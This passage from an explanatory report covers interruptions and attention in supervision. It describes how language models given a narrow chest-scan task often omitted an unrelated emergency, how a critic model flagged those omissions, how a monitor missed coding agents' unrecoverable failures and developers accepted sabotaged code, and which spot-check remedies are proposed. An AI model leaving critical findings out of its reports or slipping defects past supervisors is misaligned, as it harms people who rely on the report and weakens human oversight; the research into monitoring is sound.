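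After the interruption, students without a tool took their first action in 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 3.0 seconds for those with the timeline and 2.6 for those with the table. Both tool groups also moved their eyes between fewer areas of the screen. They defended the ship less well whether or not they had been interrupted, although the difference was statistically significant only for the timeline.

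In the 40 seconds after an interruption, the students looked at the timeline only 7% of the time and at the table 5%. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that the added workload may have caused attentional tunneling elsewhere on the screen, but they did not test this directly. The students without a tool looked mostly at the edge of the radar, which held little useful information. The researchers guess that these students were trying to take in the radar and the aircraft data at once.

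The study is only indirect evidence about attention capture, because nothing broke and no aircraft turned hostile during the interruptions. It does suggest why the NASA system succeeded where these tools failed. NASA's system took over steps the pilots would otherwise have done, while the timeline and the table gave the students more to read. The table also mixed trivial changes with important ones. Training may explain part of the difference too, because the students had only a tutorial and a few practice sessions.

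### An AI system as the second watcher

A second AI system could check the first one's work without getting tired or caught up in a repair, but AI systems can also leave out a serious problem when given a narrow task. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave language models 64 written descriptions of chest scans, each mentioning a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart.

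Four models reported the emergency almost every time when Shin asked for all significant findings, but in 8% to 53% of cases when he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. More capable models were not reliably safer. In a smaller test of three more advanced models, two almost never mentioned the emergency when the task was narrow, while Claude Opus 4.8 usually did.

The emergency was in the text and the models could report it, so they probably left it out because nobody had asked for it. The cause differs from that of a person's inattentional blindness, but the result is the same for someone who relies on the report.

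Shin then had a second model, the critic, compare each narrow report with the original description and flag any missing critical finding. In 24 scenarios, the first model had omitted every emergency, and the critic flagged them all. In another 24 scenarios with no emergency, the critic raised three false alerts, none of which reported a nonexistent emergency. One was an objection to the advice about the nodule, and the other two were about reassuring details the report had left out.

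Three false alerts in 24 cases is 12.5%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. If the rate is 12.5% and one case in 100 contains an emergency that the first report omits, then in 1,000 cases the critic would raise 10 true alerts and about 124 false ones, so only about one alert in 13 would be true. Operators might soon learn to ignore its alerts, as they do other alarms that are usually false.

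Short descriptions that stated each emergency in words also made the test easier. Other AI models judged the answers. The monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested on coding agents had to follow long runs with no such statements, and it missed most of the unrecoverable failures. Shin's first model might not have needed a critic if he had asked it a broader question. He argues that asking every system to report everything would take too many resources in practice, but he did not compare the resources the two approaches use.

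### Remedies tried with people who supervise AI agents

Researchers have mostly tested changes to what agents' supervisors see on the screen, with mixed results in the experiments described earlier. An automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people refused. People found more silent defects after feedback on the ones they had missed, though practice may explain part of that improvement. Seeing a list of an agent's requirements and assumptions did not help people catch more wrong answers, and many developers accepted sabotaged code despite a warning. The test of a dashboard that flags agents needing attention did not measure how many errors people caught.

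None of these experiments tested the remedies while a supervisor was busy with another agent's failure, and none tested removing a display, assigning a second person to watch, or scheduling questions. For agents, those three measures remain proposals, although the tests in other fields give some idea of how they might work.

Display removal would need the most adapting. The robot's interface detected the low battery, but a dashboard gets no signal of a silent defect, so it could use a timer instead. Every ten minutes, it could hide the failing test and show the developer a sample of another agent's changes, along with a specific question. For the agent merging customer records, the question might be whether two merged customers have different dates of birth.

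If each check took 30 seconds, a 20-minute repair would include two of them and take about a minute longer. A check could still miss the damage. If 5% of the merges were wrong and the developer looked at 10 chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad merge would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Two checks would raise the chance to about 64%, if the developer recognized a bad merge on seeing it. An automated search for conflicting birth dates could cover every record, but someone would first have to think to look for them.
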